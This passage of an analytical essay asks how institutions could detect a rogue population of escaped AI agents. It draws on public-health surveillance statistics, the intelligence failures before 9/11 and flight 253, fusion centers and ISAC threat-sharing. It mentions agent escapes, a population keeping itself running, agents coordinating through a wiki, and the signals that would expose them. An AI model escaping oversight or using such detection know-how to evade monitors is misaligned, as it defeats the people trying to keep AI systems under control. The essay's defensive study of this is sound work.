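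England's health service data show that such figures are realistic. Lake and colleagues describe a system that checks more than 12,000 series of daily counts, such as calls about fever in one region, and raises about 100 alarms a day. Staff score each alarm on its size, whether it is a repeat, whether it goes against the national trend and whether other systems show it too. They refer the more worrying ones to a consultant, who scored fewer than 600 of the 67,505 alarms raised between August 2013 and October 2015. Experts judged that about one alarm in a thousand needed public health action and six in a thousand needed further watching. These judgements don't prove that all the dismissed alarms were harmless.

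Searching more combinations of data produces more false alarms. Twenty traits of an account can form 1,140 different sets of three. If each set has a 1% chance of looking suspicious by coincidence, an innocent group will show about 11 suspicious patterns on average. An analyst who reports only the most striking one, without saying how many sets were searched, will make a coincidence look like a discovery. To reduce this risk, analysts can demand stronger evidence for each pattern as they test more of them, choose the patterns before looking at the data, or wait to see whether a pattern lasts. *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* tests rules that sound an alarm only after several suspicious days in a row, which limits false alarms but delays the warning.

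### Early warning from weak signals in public health

Public health agencies have been combining weak signals for more than 20 years. *Syndromic surveillance* looks for outbreaks in symptoms and behaviour, such as emergency visits for vomiting or sales of diarrhoea medicine, before doctors have a diagnosis. As in the search for rogue agents, the data come from organisations that collect them for other reasons, and almost every record has a harmless explanation. Health agencies have the great advantage that real outbreaks happen often enough to test the method.

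In *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, Balter, Weiss and colleagues reviewed 236 signals of vomiting or diarrhoea from November 2001 to August 2004. Some citywide signals reflected the yearly waves of norovirus and rotavirus, but none of the 138 local signals led investigators to an outbreak. The surveillance system also detected none of the 49 stomach outbreaks that the health department heard about in other ways and investigated over the same period.

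In 36 of the 49, few or no patients had gone to an emergency department, so no statistical method could have found them in those data. In other cases, patients went to hospitals outside the system, arrived over several weeks, or had a group code such as "school incident" that the software could not translate into a symptom. A search for rogue agents could fail in the same ways, for example if the agents used only a small hosting company that sent no data to the center.

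A school outbreak also shows how hindsight can mislead. About 150 children fell ill, and 65 went to a hospital that was not in the system. When Balter and colleagues later added that hospital's data, they found six diarrhoea cases in the school's postal area where the model expected 0.2. Even so, that cluster would have ranked only 25th among the 138 local signals, and staff probably would not have investigated it. Looking only at school-age children would have given stronger signals, but nobody knew in advance which age group to check. Routinely checking four age groups and three combinations of symptoms would have added 296 signals a year to a system that had been producing about 86. The same problem faces anyone who looks back at the intelligence failures of 2001 and 2009 for the combination of reports that should have stood out.

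Even a correct signal could take weeks to confirm. During a citywide rise in February 2004, the department gave clinics 20 kits for collecting samples from children. Families returned samples from ten children, and the laboratory tested five for viruses and found norovirus in four. The results arrived six weeks after the investigation began. Staff who lacked information often waited to see whether a signal continued the next day, which used up some of the time the system was meant to save.

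Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, measured how much time a system of this kind could save. They simulated 3,000 anthrax attacks, added the patients to real clinic records from the area around Norfolk, Virginia, and ran a CUSUM detector. Doctors who tested patients' blood would have discovered the attacks after about four days. At one false alarm every ten days, the detector found 51% to 59% of attacks before the doctors did and saved about a day on average. At one every 40 days, it was earlier in only 19% to 28% of attacks and saved about eight hours on average. Some health departments wait a day for a second alarm before they act, which could cancel the benefit.

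Pooling likelihood ratios has done better than this in at least one test. In *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance with cumulative evidence*, Struchen, Vial and Andersson (2017) used Swiss records of cattle deaths to simulate outbreaks that raised deaths among both newborn calves and other cattle. Their method combined the ratios from both series over 30 days and allowed for late reports. They compared it with a standard method that looks for days with unusually high counts, setting both so strictly that a typical year had no false alarm. The pooled method found 92% of the smaller outbreaks, with a median delay of 7.5 days, while the standard method found 52%, with a median delay of 23.5 days. Both methods found more than 94% of the larger outbreaks.

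This is good evidence for adding up weak signals, but the researchers helped the pooled method by giving it an accurate description of the outbreaks they had simulated, which nobody could do for a rogue population. When they set it up to detect large, fast outbreaks, it missed more of the small ones.

Results elsewhere vary widely. *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system* reports 40 signals in 15 months in rural China. Five were confirmed outbreaks, a far higher share than in England. In a test described in *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting*, the Solomon Islands system detected 11.8% of outbreaks that caused a small rise in cases and 40.5% of those that caused a very large one. Getsova and Rangelova (2026), in *Syndromic Surveillance*, found many studies in which signals came two to fourteen days before laboratory reports, but call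 the evidence mixed.

Many of these successes also come from looking back at old data. In *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries*, Mutawalli, Dyda and colleagues (2026) found ten studies that met their criteria, eight of them entirely retrospective. For at least seven, they list no reported public health response. In *Syndromic surveillance*, Smith, Elliot and colleagues (2019) draw on two decades of experience in England. They value these systems for following seasonal flu and for reassuring officials during events such as the 2012 Olympics, but think very few could detect a small number of early cases after a biological or chemical attack. They also see little agreement on how best to combine different sources. If the comparison holds, a center that pooled signals about AI agents would be more likely to notice a large, fast-growing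 population than a small new one.

### Estimating the ratios with staged exercises

The likelihood ratios for rogue agents are unknown. The 10s and 30s above are invented, and Bollinger and colleagues' ratings of high, medium and low detection value can't be converted into numbers. Weak signals in medicine may offer a rough comparison. Getsova and Rangelova give a sensitivity of 47.34% and a specificity of 91.95% for emergency department data, a likelihood ratio of about 6, though they warn that their figures are illustrative and not properly pooled. Four independent signals with that ratio would raise the probability from one in a million to only about 0.13%.

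As with linking records, only one of the two frequencies in each ratio is easy to estimate. An institution can count how often a signal appears among its ordinary customers, but it needs examples of rogue groups to estimate how often the signal appears in them. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely used system for collecting near misses, which help to fill this gap in other high-risk fields.

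Staged exercises could supply some examples. Organisers would run known agents under close control and give them a budget, accounts and a task such as keeping themselves running for a month. The agents would rent servers, make payments and use models at institutions that had agreed to take part. The staff who review alerts would not know which customers were staged. The organisers would then compare the agents' own logs with what each institution had flagged. If a signal appeared in 120 of 200 staged groups (60%) and in 2% of ordinary ones, its likelihood ratio would be 30. The exercise would also show which signals tend to appear together and how long each one takes to reach the centre.

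A cheaper version would follow Buckeridge and colleagues and insert simulated agent records into real data. This avoids releasing agents onto outside services, which is a serious concern after the escapes of 2026. However, it tests only the software and depends on the designers' guesses about how agents behave. Live exercises have a milder form of this second weakness, because agents following an organiser's plan may not act like an unplanned population.

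With only 20 staged groups, of which 12 showed the signal, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 20 to 40. Multiplying several ratios together compounds the error. Four ratios of 20 give a probability of 14%, and four of 40 give 72%. Exercises also can't measure the base rate, because the organisers choose how many rogue groups to create. If only one group in ten million were rogue, four ratios of 30 would give 7.5% instead of 45%.

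## What the failures before 9/11 and Christmas 2009 show about unconnected evidence

Nobody has a confirmed rogue agent population to study, but official inquiries have examined in detail two cases in which American agencies held separate pieces of evidence about a terrorist plot and did not combine them. On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. On 25 December 2009, a passenger tried to blow up Northwest flight 253 as it descended towards Detroit. After the first attack, Congress created a center to combine such evidence, so the second case is a rough test of that remedy.

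### Three fragments in the summer of 2001

Intelligence agencies knew in the summer of 2001 that al-Qaeda was planning something big. According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the warnings gave few details of time, place or method, and most pointed to targets overseas.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) describes a memo that Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote to headquarters on 10 July. Williams suspected that Osama bin Laden was sending students to American flight schools, because an unusual number of people of interest to the FBI were attending them in Arizona. He asked headquarters to list the schools, build contacts with them, discuss his theory with other agencies and seek access to applicants' visa information. Headquarters did none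 of this. The managers of the two units he addressed did not see the memo until after the attacks, and the New York office, which also received it, took no action.

The obstacle to sharing the memo was office routine, not law. A paper could reach the right unit without reaching the person in charge. Williams was worried about bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots, and the 9/11 Commission doubts that prompt action on his memo would have uncovered the plot. Prompt action might still have made headquarters take the next case more seriously.

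That case began in mid-August, when the FBI's Minneapolis office started investigating Zacarias Moussaoui. He knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747, and he could not plausibly explain the $32,000 in his bank account. The case agent suspected a hijacking plan, and immigration officers arrested Moussaoui for overstaying his visa. The agent wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop, but FBI headquarters saw too little evidence of a crime for an ordinary warrant. A foreign intelligence warrant required probable cause that he was an agent of a "foreign power". French officials linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but headquarters did not think that was enough.

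The law was an obstacle here, but either of two further facts would have overcome it. British intelligence received the FBI's request for help on 21 August but did not treat it as a priority, and learned only after the attacks that Moussaoui had been at an al-Qaeda training camp. The FBI also learned too late that Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist who was already cooperating with American investigators, recognised Moussaoui from the Afghan camps.

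Many people knew about the arrest itself. George Tenet, the head of the CIA, received a briefing on 23 August titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He saw it as the FBI's case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House. The FBI's acting director first heard of the arrest on 11 September. On 4 September the FBI sent the known facts to six other agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but left out the case agent's opinion that Moussaoui planned to hijack a plane, which was what made the facts alarming.

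The CIA had held the third fragment since early 2000. In January its officers tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the future hijackers, to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur, and learned that Mihdhar had a US visa. In March they learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), some 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the men's travel. Nobody put either man on the State Department's watchlist until late August 2001.

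On 5 January 2000, an FBI officer working at the CIA drafted a message to the FBI, but nobody sent it, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. The same day, a CIA officer told colleagues by cable that the information had already gone to the FBI, so anyone who read the cable had reason to think no further action was needed. The inspector general's team could neither confirm nor disprove the cable's claim. VOA's *Government Report Finds FBI Missed Clues About Terrorists Who Planned 2001 Attacks* reports a less innocent finding by the Justice Department's inspector general, that a CIA supervisor had stopped an agent from sending the FBI information on one of the hijackers. The two accounts may concern the same message.

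A second chance came on 11 June 2001, when CIA and FBI analysts met FBI agents investigating the bombing of the warship USS Cole. According to the 9/11 Commission, the analysts showed the agents photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, but nobody asked him about them and he did not mention them. He later said he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst had found relevant reports from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, but their markings barred her from sharing them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's approval. Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on 4 July.

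In late August, the FBI finally began to look for him. The same analyst marked the request to the New York office "Routine", which gave it 30 days to respond. An experienced agent from the Cole case asked to join the search, but she told him he couldn't because of "the wall", the rules that separated intelligence work from criminal investigations. She had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have searched under his existing case, and the NSA had approved passing him its information. The job went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

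Habit was the main obstacle in 2000. In August 2001 the main obstacles were a mistaken belief about the law and the low priority that headquarters gave the search. Both men had used their real names in the United States, but the 9/11 Commission thinks that even without these obstacles, investigators would have needed luck as well as skill to find them in time.

By the end of August, FBI headquarters had Williams's memo, was arguing with Minneapolis about Moussaoui and had begun searching for Mihdhar. The Justice Department's Inspector General concluded that the same systemic problems had significantly affected all three cases. Nobody working on them connected them with the warnings that were alarming senior officials.

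The CIA also missed a simpler link in its own files. Since April, analysts had been studying reports about someone called "Mukhtar", who seemed to be planning attacks. In June, a source reported that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who directed the 9/11 plot, was recruiting people to go to the United States for bin Laden. On 28 August, the CIA received a cable giving Mohammed's nickname as Mukhtar. An exact match on the alias would have joined the records, but the CIA had assigned Mohammed to a branch that hunted fugitives and did no analysis. After the attacks, investigators discovered that Mohammed had also been in contact with a telephone that an associate used to reach Moussaoui. That link would have been harder to find because it required help from Germany.

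### Flight 253 and the center built to prevent a repeat

Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, boarded flight 253 with explosives hidden on him. Senators Feinstein and Bond, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in a joint statement that the attack had failed only because the bomb did not explode.

Abdulmutallab's father told American embassy staff in Nigeria about him. After the meeting, the staff recommended putting him on the No Fly List, and officials suspected him of involvement with extremists in Yemen. The CIA and the NSA had other reports that mentioned or partly identified him. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) keeps the contents of most of these reports classified, so outsiders can't judge how clearly they pointed to an attack on an airliner.

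Staff at CIA headquarters and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) decided that the evidence on Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab justified only an entry in a general database of suspected terrorists. An entry there did not stop anyone from boarding a plane; that required being on a watchlist. The analysts believed the rules did not let them give extra weight to a recommendation from the field. The NCTC's watchlisting office processed whatever other agencies sent and did not routinely look for more evidence about the people in its files. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that a search could have turned up enough to recommend him for a watchlist.

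A consular officer also failed to find Abdulmutallab's valid American visa. The Committee thinks a search by passport number, or one that allowed for inexact matches, would probably have found it. The State Department could then have revoked the visa without waiting for the intelligence agencies.

Congress had created the NCTC after 9/11 to be the main government organisation for "analyzing and integrating all intelligence" on terrorism, while states and cities set up their own fusion centers. In views added to the Committee's report, Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr pointed out that the NCTC was the only intelligence agency with access to every intelligence database and to law enforcement information. They said both the NCTC and the CIA could see all the relevant reports on Abdulmutallab.

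Having access to the evidence did not ensure that anyone examined it. The NCTC's daily threat report covered only the most serious threats, and no single office examined the rest. The NCTC's analysts, like those at the CIA and NSA, were concentrating on possible attacks in Yemen. They had to search several databases separately and rely on memory to connect what they found. When the Committee asked who was responsible, the NCTC replied that "no one entity" in the intelligence community had sole responsibility for connecting the dots.

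The Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 points of failure, two about the visa and the watchlists and twelve about why nobody had connected the intelligence. Dennis Blair, then the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies, unlike in 2001, had collected and shared the information but failed to understand it. Senators Chambliss and Burr disagreed. The list partly supports them, because the CIA did not distribute one key report until after the attack, and a misconfigured account kept an FBI analyst from seeing other reports. But those faults don't explain why the NCTC also missed the connection.

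### Signals, noise and hindsight

Both inquiries worked backwards from a known attacker, which makes it easy to pick out the reports that mattered. Roberta Wohlstetter described this problem in her work on Pearl Harbor. She distinguished signals of the real attack from the surrounding noise, and wrote that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant signals". The 9/11 Commission's chapter "Foresight—and Hindsight" opens with her warning.

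In 2001, the clues to the 9/11 plot were mixed in with many unrelated reports. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, testified that warnings about terrorism numbered in the tens of thousands, and probably the hundreds of thousands. The FBI had about 70 open investigations that it considered related to bin Laden. The FAA had said it was not unusual for people from the Middle East to attend American flight schools, so Moussaoui's enrolment alone was weak evidence. Other reports that year concerned hostage-taking, embassies and the July summit of world leaders in Genoa. If al-Qaeda had attacked the summit, investigators would have found a trail of warnings about that too. After the attempt on flight 253, officials told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the reports on Abdulmutallab had been among thousands of others, and that other threats had seemed more pressing.

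Later critics thought the Commission had misdescribed the failure. Schmitt, in a Hoover Institution book chapter, found it striking that the Commission said so little about analysis and blamed a lack of "imagination" instead of explaining why analysts had misread their evidence. Slate's *Show Me the Money* also objected to that word, but argued that many people had predicted a similar attack and nobody in power had felt compelled to act.

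The 9/11 Commission has a better answer to the hindsight objection than these criticisms suggest. American intelligence agencies already had a method for avoiding surprise attacks, which starts by listing the likely signs in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology's seven warning signs for AI are based on the same method. An analyst who has listed "suspects learning to fly large jets" can recognise that sign without knowing what attack will follow. The Commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never made such a list for attacks with aircraft. FAA analysts had already described a "suicide hijacking operation" in 1999, though they thought it unlikely.

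The Commission still chose its example after the attack. A list drawn up in 2000 would also have included signs of truck bombs, boat attacks and poisonings, each with its own false alarms, so flight training would have been one item among many. But the Commission based its case mainly on other kinds of evidence. Seven of the ten missed opportunities it listed concerned Mihdhar and Hazmi, two men whose names the CIA already had, and the ten do not include Williams's memo.

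### Dahl's case for precise warnings

In *The Plots that Failed* (2011), the intelligence scholar Erik Dahl studied unsuccessful attacks on the United States and found that most failed because police or intelligence officers had obtained precise information about a specific plot by a specific group. Few failed because a skilled analyst had linked subtle clues. In remarks published by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Dahl said he had expected the opposite but had found many cases in which analysts connected the dots brilliantly and it "didn't do any good".

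In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compared failures with successes and argued that preventing an attack takes both precise information and leaders who are willing to listen and act. He also disputes the usual account of Pearl Harbor. According to a review from Air University Press, he thinks the Americans lacked precise intelligence about the attack and that decision-makers responded poorly to what they had. If so, sorting the signals better would have achieved little. In a Belfer Center policy brief, he concluded that imagination and reorganisation would not prevent future disasters either.

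Dahl studied successes systematically, which is an advantage over the official inquiries, which concentrated on failures. But his evidence may understate the value of vague clues. A foiled plot often ends in court, where precise evidence matters most, and the hunch that made an officer start looking may never enter the record.

The two sides also disagree less than it first appears. The CIA's information about Mihdhar and Hazmi was precise and included names, a visa and a flight. It lacked a recipient who was ready to act, which is Dahl's second condition, and such a recipient would have got it through sharing. Both sides can also cite the weeks before the millennium celebrations. In December 1999, a customs officer caught Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border. The 9/11 Commission describes an unusual flow of information afterwards, which reached even local police and airport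 managers. It gives much of the credit to shared information, but the sharing became urgent because officers in Jordan and at the border had already made specific arrests.

Flight 253 is harder for Dahl to explain. To justify watchlisting Abdulmutallab, analysts needed to combine biographical information about him with threat information from other reports. That required fusion, but only the modest kind that involves searching several databases for one man rather than finding a grand pattern in thousands of unrelated clues.

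### Sharing and the ownership of a question

Sharing was necessary where one agency needed information that only another could supply. The FBI had no reason to search for Mihdhar in the United States until it knew about his visa. Its Minneapolis office could not get its warrant without linking Moussaoui to al-Qaeda, and the British or Ressam could have provided that link. But wider distribution would have done little for other evidence. Williams's memo reached FBI headquarters, news of Moussaoui reached the head of the CIA, and the reports on Abdulmutallab were available to the NCTC.

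After both failures, officials described responsibility as shared. The CIA's deputy director for operations told the 9/11 Commission that everyone involved was responsible for following Mihdhar and Hazmi across borders. The head of the agency's al-Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct the case, and he paid no attention when the agency lost track of the two men. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests without an attending physician to make sure they work as a team. The NSA could have found Hazmi's full name in its own database, but it did not look because no one asked it to.

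The best evidence that an owner matters comes from the CIA's files, where one analyst with a definite question connected in four weeks what dozens of readers had not connected in eighteen months. In the summer of 2001, a CIA official asked an FBI analyst assigned to the agency, whom the Commission calls "Mary", to go through the Kuala Lumpur material again in her free time. She started on 24 July and found the cable about Mihdhar's visa that day. By 21 August she had found the cable about Hazmi's flight, and the next day she and a colleague learned from immigration officials that Mihdhar had re-entered the country.

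"Mary's" success also shows that a question needs more than someone willing to pursue it. She had no formal assignment, and the search that followed had low priority. In 2009, by contrast, the NCTC had a mandate from Congress, but nobody on its staff had the job of asking what else the government knew about Abdulmutallab. Chambliss and Burr accepted that overlapping work by several agencies can catch mistakes, but they wanted one agency to bear final responsibility. That is a sensible reading of the two failures, though failures alone cannot show how often giving one agency clear responsibility works.

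OpenAI had a similar gap in 2026, when what its staff learned from the June alert did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response in time. A useful question about a rogue population would be as narrow as the one "Mary" had, such as which other accounts have used a particular storage service or set of stolen credentials. If institutions were told to watch for signs of rogue AI, each could assume that another was doing it.

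### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

In some ways, AI agents might be easier to link to one another than the hijackers were. Copies of one agent may follow the same instructions, use the same unusual tools and repeat the same mistakes, so an investigator who has identified one copy can search for others by traits that lawful users of the same model lack. Agents that coordinate in writing may also leave the kind of precise evidence that Dahl values, and investigators could find it without recruiting an informant. For example, the notes on the German-language wiki were open to any reader who could recognise them.

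Another difference is that a warning about a hijacking is useless once the plane has crashed, while a rogue agent population can keep itself running. Investigators who connect the evidence late may therefore still stop some of the copies, although they will probably have more to find.

On the other hand, the agencies of 2001 and 2009 belonged to one government and already had channels for sharing reports. Cloud companies, banks and AI labs often have no such channels, and they have no equivalent of a watchlist that they all check before accepting a customer.

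The lack of past cases to learn from may matter most. By 2001, the CIA and FBI had investigated al-Qaeda's bombings of two American embassies and the Cole, and they had photographs, captured suspects and a source who could identify a senior operative. Even with that record, they did not list flight training as a sign to watch for. According to the Belfer Center's summary of Dahl's preliminary findings, agencies most often foil attacks after an earlier successful attack has focused their attention. The attack on Hugging Face may partly focus attention in this way, as Ressam's arrest did in 1999. But the attacking agents had an owner who could search their transcripts, so analysts still have no example of the evidence a population without an owner would leave behind.

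## Fusion centers and information sharing and analysis centers: methods and results

Most traces of a rogue agent population would lie outside the federal agencies that failed to connect the evidence in 2001 and 2009. Fusion centers and information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) also bring in local police and private industry. Both have existed for more than 20 years, so there is a record of what they have produced. To compare them, suppose that the hospital in the invented case reports its forty minutes of failed logins to each in turn.

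### From a police report to Washington

The fusion center model comes from Los Angeles County, where John Sullivan of the sheriff's department set up the Terrorism Early Warning Group in the late 1990s. It brought together police, firefighters and health officials, and looked at disease reports as well as crime. During an emergency it also advised the commanders, so its analysts knew who would use their work. After the attacks of 2001, states and cities opened similar offices with federal grants. By February 2018 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) recognised 79 of them, and many covered ordinary crime and natural disasters as well as terrorism.

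If the hospital calls the city police, an officer may write a suspicious activity report (different from the bank filing of the same name) and send it to the fusion center. An analyst checks whether the conduct fits a national list of behaviours that can precede terrorism or other crimes. The analyst then searches police databases for related records and either closes the report or enters it in a system that the FBI and other centers can search. If intelligence agencies might be interested, a DHS officer stationed at the center can draft a separate report for Washington, where intelligence, legal, privacy and civil liberties staff review it before publication.

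The databases the analyst can search don't contain the cloud company's billing records or the AI lab's login records. The analyst could ask for them, but a few failed logins would hardly justify a legal demand, and the hospital would probably hear nothing more.

### The Senate investigation of 2012

In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*, which is still the most detailed study of what the centers sent to the federal government. The subcommittee's staff read more than 600 draft intelligence reports that DHS officers filed from the centers over 13 months, starting in April 2009.

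DHS reviewers cancelled 188 of the 574 unclassified drafts because the drafts contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect citizens' privacy and lawful activities. Of the 386 that DHS published, nearly 300 had no evident connection with terrorism, and many of those concerned drugs or smuggling. Some of the 94 about terrorism repeated old news stories. Others described police encounters with people on a watchlist, but the FBI had already reported those encounters to the National Counterterrorism Center by a faster route. An analyst who received both reports could have mistaken one encounter for two.

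The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to stop an active plot. They blamed this partly on incentives and training. DHS set quotas for the number of reports and required only about a week of training before officers began filing them. One draft from California described a leaflet in which a motorcycle club advised its members to be courteous to the police. A supervisor stopped the draft because nothing in the leaflet was illegal.

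A low share of relevant reports does not by itself show that the centers failed. About one draft in six had some link to terrorism, which compares well with the alarms from England's health surveillance. But a draft counted as relevant if it only touched on the subject, and the 13 months included plots that the centers could have found, such as Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway. The delays and duplicates are harder to excuse than the irrelevant reports, because better procedures could have reduced them.

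The centers could also do harm when they did link fragments, as in Illinois in November 2011. A water pump had burned out in a small district, and the district's computer records showed a login from a Russian internet address five months earlier. Analysts at the state's fusion center reported that Russian hackers had disabled the pump, and DHS intelligence officials repeated this as fact in a briefing that went to Congress. The FBI found that the pump had burned out but that the rest of the account was wrong. The login came from a contractor, Jim Mimlitz, who told *Wired* that he had been on holiday in Russia when the district asked him to check something. The login and the pump failure were both real, but nobody had called Mimlitz, although his name was beside the login in the records.

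### Local work, later reviews and civil liberties

DHS called the Senate findings outdated and inaccurate. According to Security Magazine, it also complained that the investigators had focused on the information the program produced and ignored what local governments gained from contact with federal intelligence officials. The subcommittee's parent committee defended the centers. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark* quotes the committee's claim that the centers had played a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases".

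The complaint about the sample is partly fair, because the investigators counted reports to DHS, which are only one of the centers' products. If an analyst helped a local detective identify a burglar, or told a police chief that a threatening rumour was false, the sample would miss it. After Hurricane Irma in 2017, the director of the US Virgin Islands center traced an American couple whom a landslide had trapped for a week, and intelligence reports don't record that kind of work either. The defence is weaker on terrorism, because the investigators also checked four cases that DHS presented as successes and could not confirm that the centers had contributed as much as DHS claimed.

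Later reviews were more favorable but did not settle whether the centers worked. The House Homeland Security Committee's *McCaul, King Release Report on National Network of Fusion Centers* (2013) announced a study by the committee's majority staff, who had visited 32 of the 78 centers. The staff considered the network a national asset but criticised performance measures based on the number of reports rather than their quality. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had already urged DHS to develop standard measures of the centers' results and value. DHS agreed and began assessing each center every year.

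Those assessments mainly covered capabilities, such as whether a center could receive, analyse and distribute threat information, but a center can have all the right procedures and still find nothing. GAO interviewed staff at only 10 of the 78 centers and warned that their answers did not represent the rest. Staff at 68 of the 78 centers answered a survey for a second review by the House Homeland Security Committee, published in 2017. They complained of limited access to classified and unclassified information, and the committee thought DHS was giving them too little technical help with cyber threats. A center with those problems would struggle with the hospital's log.

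In 2012, estimates of federal spending on the fusion center network ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion. The ACLU noted that DHS could not say how much support it gave any individual center, and argued that the centers operated without meaningful federal oversight.

Fusion centers have a poor record on civil liberties. In 2009 a Missouri center treated support for third-party political candidates as a possible sign of militia membership. The same year a Virginia center named historically black colleges in an assessment of terrorist threats. Other centers reported on a Muslim group's reading list and on talks about parenting at Muslim gatherings. The analysts had no evidence of a crime in any of these cases. Their remit to look for anything suspicious left them to decide what counted, and some included unpopular politics or religion.

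Stored reports can also be stolen. In the "BlueLeaks" breach of June 2020, hackers took about 269 gigabytes of files from a company that hosted websites for fusion centers and police departments, and activists published them. A center that held customer records from cloud providers and banks would be a more attractive target.

### The same report through an ISAC

ISACs began with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998. The directive encouraged private owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to set up a center for sharing information about attacks. It suggested modeling parts of the center on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and proposed that the center neither regulate firms nor enforce the law. Industries then created separate centers, starting with the banks' FS-ISAC in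 1999.

An ISAC usually admits only organisations in its sector, checks who they are, and charges fees based on their size. The fees pay for analysts. Members agree to confidentiality rules, and some ISACs let them report anonymously, which matters to a bank that doesn't want competitors or customers to hear about a break-in.

In the invented case, the hospital's security staff would send the internet address from their log to Health-ISAC, with the time of the logins and the usernames tried. They would also choose a label from the *Traffic Light Protocol* (TLP), which tells recipients how far they may pass the information on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version:

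- TLP:RED is for the named recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows sharing within the recipient's organisation, with those who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER also allows sharing with that organisation's clients.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the wider community, but not on public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

The labels are easy to understand, and they make people more willing to share. But they have no legal force of their own, and a cautious label can prevent fusion. If the hospital chooses AMBER, the ISAC's staff need its permission before they can send the report to the cloud company that owns the address. Two members might report the same intruder under RED, and neither would learn of the other's report unless the staff asked both to relax the label.

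Health-ISAC's analysts might check the address against earlier reports and then send it to members in *STIX* (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format that security software can read. A STIX indicator contains the pattern to look for, such as traffic from a given address, and the date from which it is valid. It can also have an expiry date, a TLP label, the author's identity and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Other STIX records describe intruders, malware or servers, and relationship records connect them, so a set of STIX files can hold the kind of graph investigators build when they link accounts. A "sighting" records that someone has seen a known indicator again.

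*TAXII* (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the set of rules for moving these files between computers. The ISAC keeps a collection of STIX records on a TAXII server, and members' software checks for new ones, perhaps every few minutes. A hospital in another city could therefore block the address on the day of the report, without anyone there reading the report.

STIX could help analysts catch circular reporting, because each record can name its author and the observation behind it. But both fields are optional, and anonymous reports omit the author. STIX's confidence score also can't replace a likelihood ratio. A hospital can be 95% confident that someone tried its login page from a particular address, but this gives analysts almost no information about whether a rogue agent was using the address.

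The other difficulty is that each sector has its own ISAC. The hospital reports to Health-ISAC, the payment firm would report to FS-ISAC, and the cloud company might belong to IT-ISAC. The centers exchange warnings, partly through a national council, but they normally pass on only what their own staff already consider a threat. Staff would never consider a prepaid card used to buy web hosting a threat. An ISAC is therefore good at warning many similar firms about one recognised attack, but less suited to combining four weak signals from four industries.

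### The rise and fall of Automated Indicator Sharing

The largest American attempt to share indicators across sectors is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, has run since 2016. Federal agencies, companies, ISACs and foreign partners can send indicators to CISA. CISA's staff and software remove personal details unrelated to the threat, and other participants download the results. GAO credits the law behind the service with giving non-federal organisations automated tools they had lacked.

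The department's inspector general criticised AIS repeatedly. A review of 2019 and 2020 by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found more participants but limited progress on quality. According to Defense One's summary, *CISA's Cyber Info-Sharing Program Didn't Always Deliver, Watchdog Says* (2022), the indicators did not always give recipients what they needed to deal with a threat. For example, a hospital's staff can block an internet address that comes with no explanation, but they can't tell what else to look for.

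The inspector general's next report, in September 2024, found that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the number of indicators shared fell by 93%, according to The Record. The inspector general attributed the loss of participants partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data, a failing highlighted in the headline of FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The number of indicators fell because one federal agency had stopped sharing them over unspecified security concerns.

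A follow-up, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives figures for each year:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

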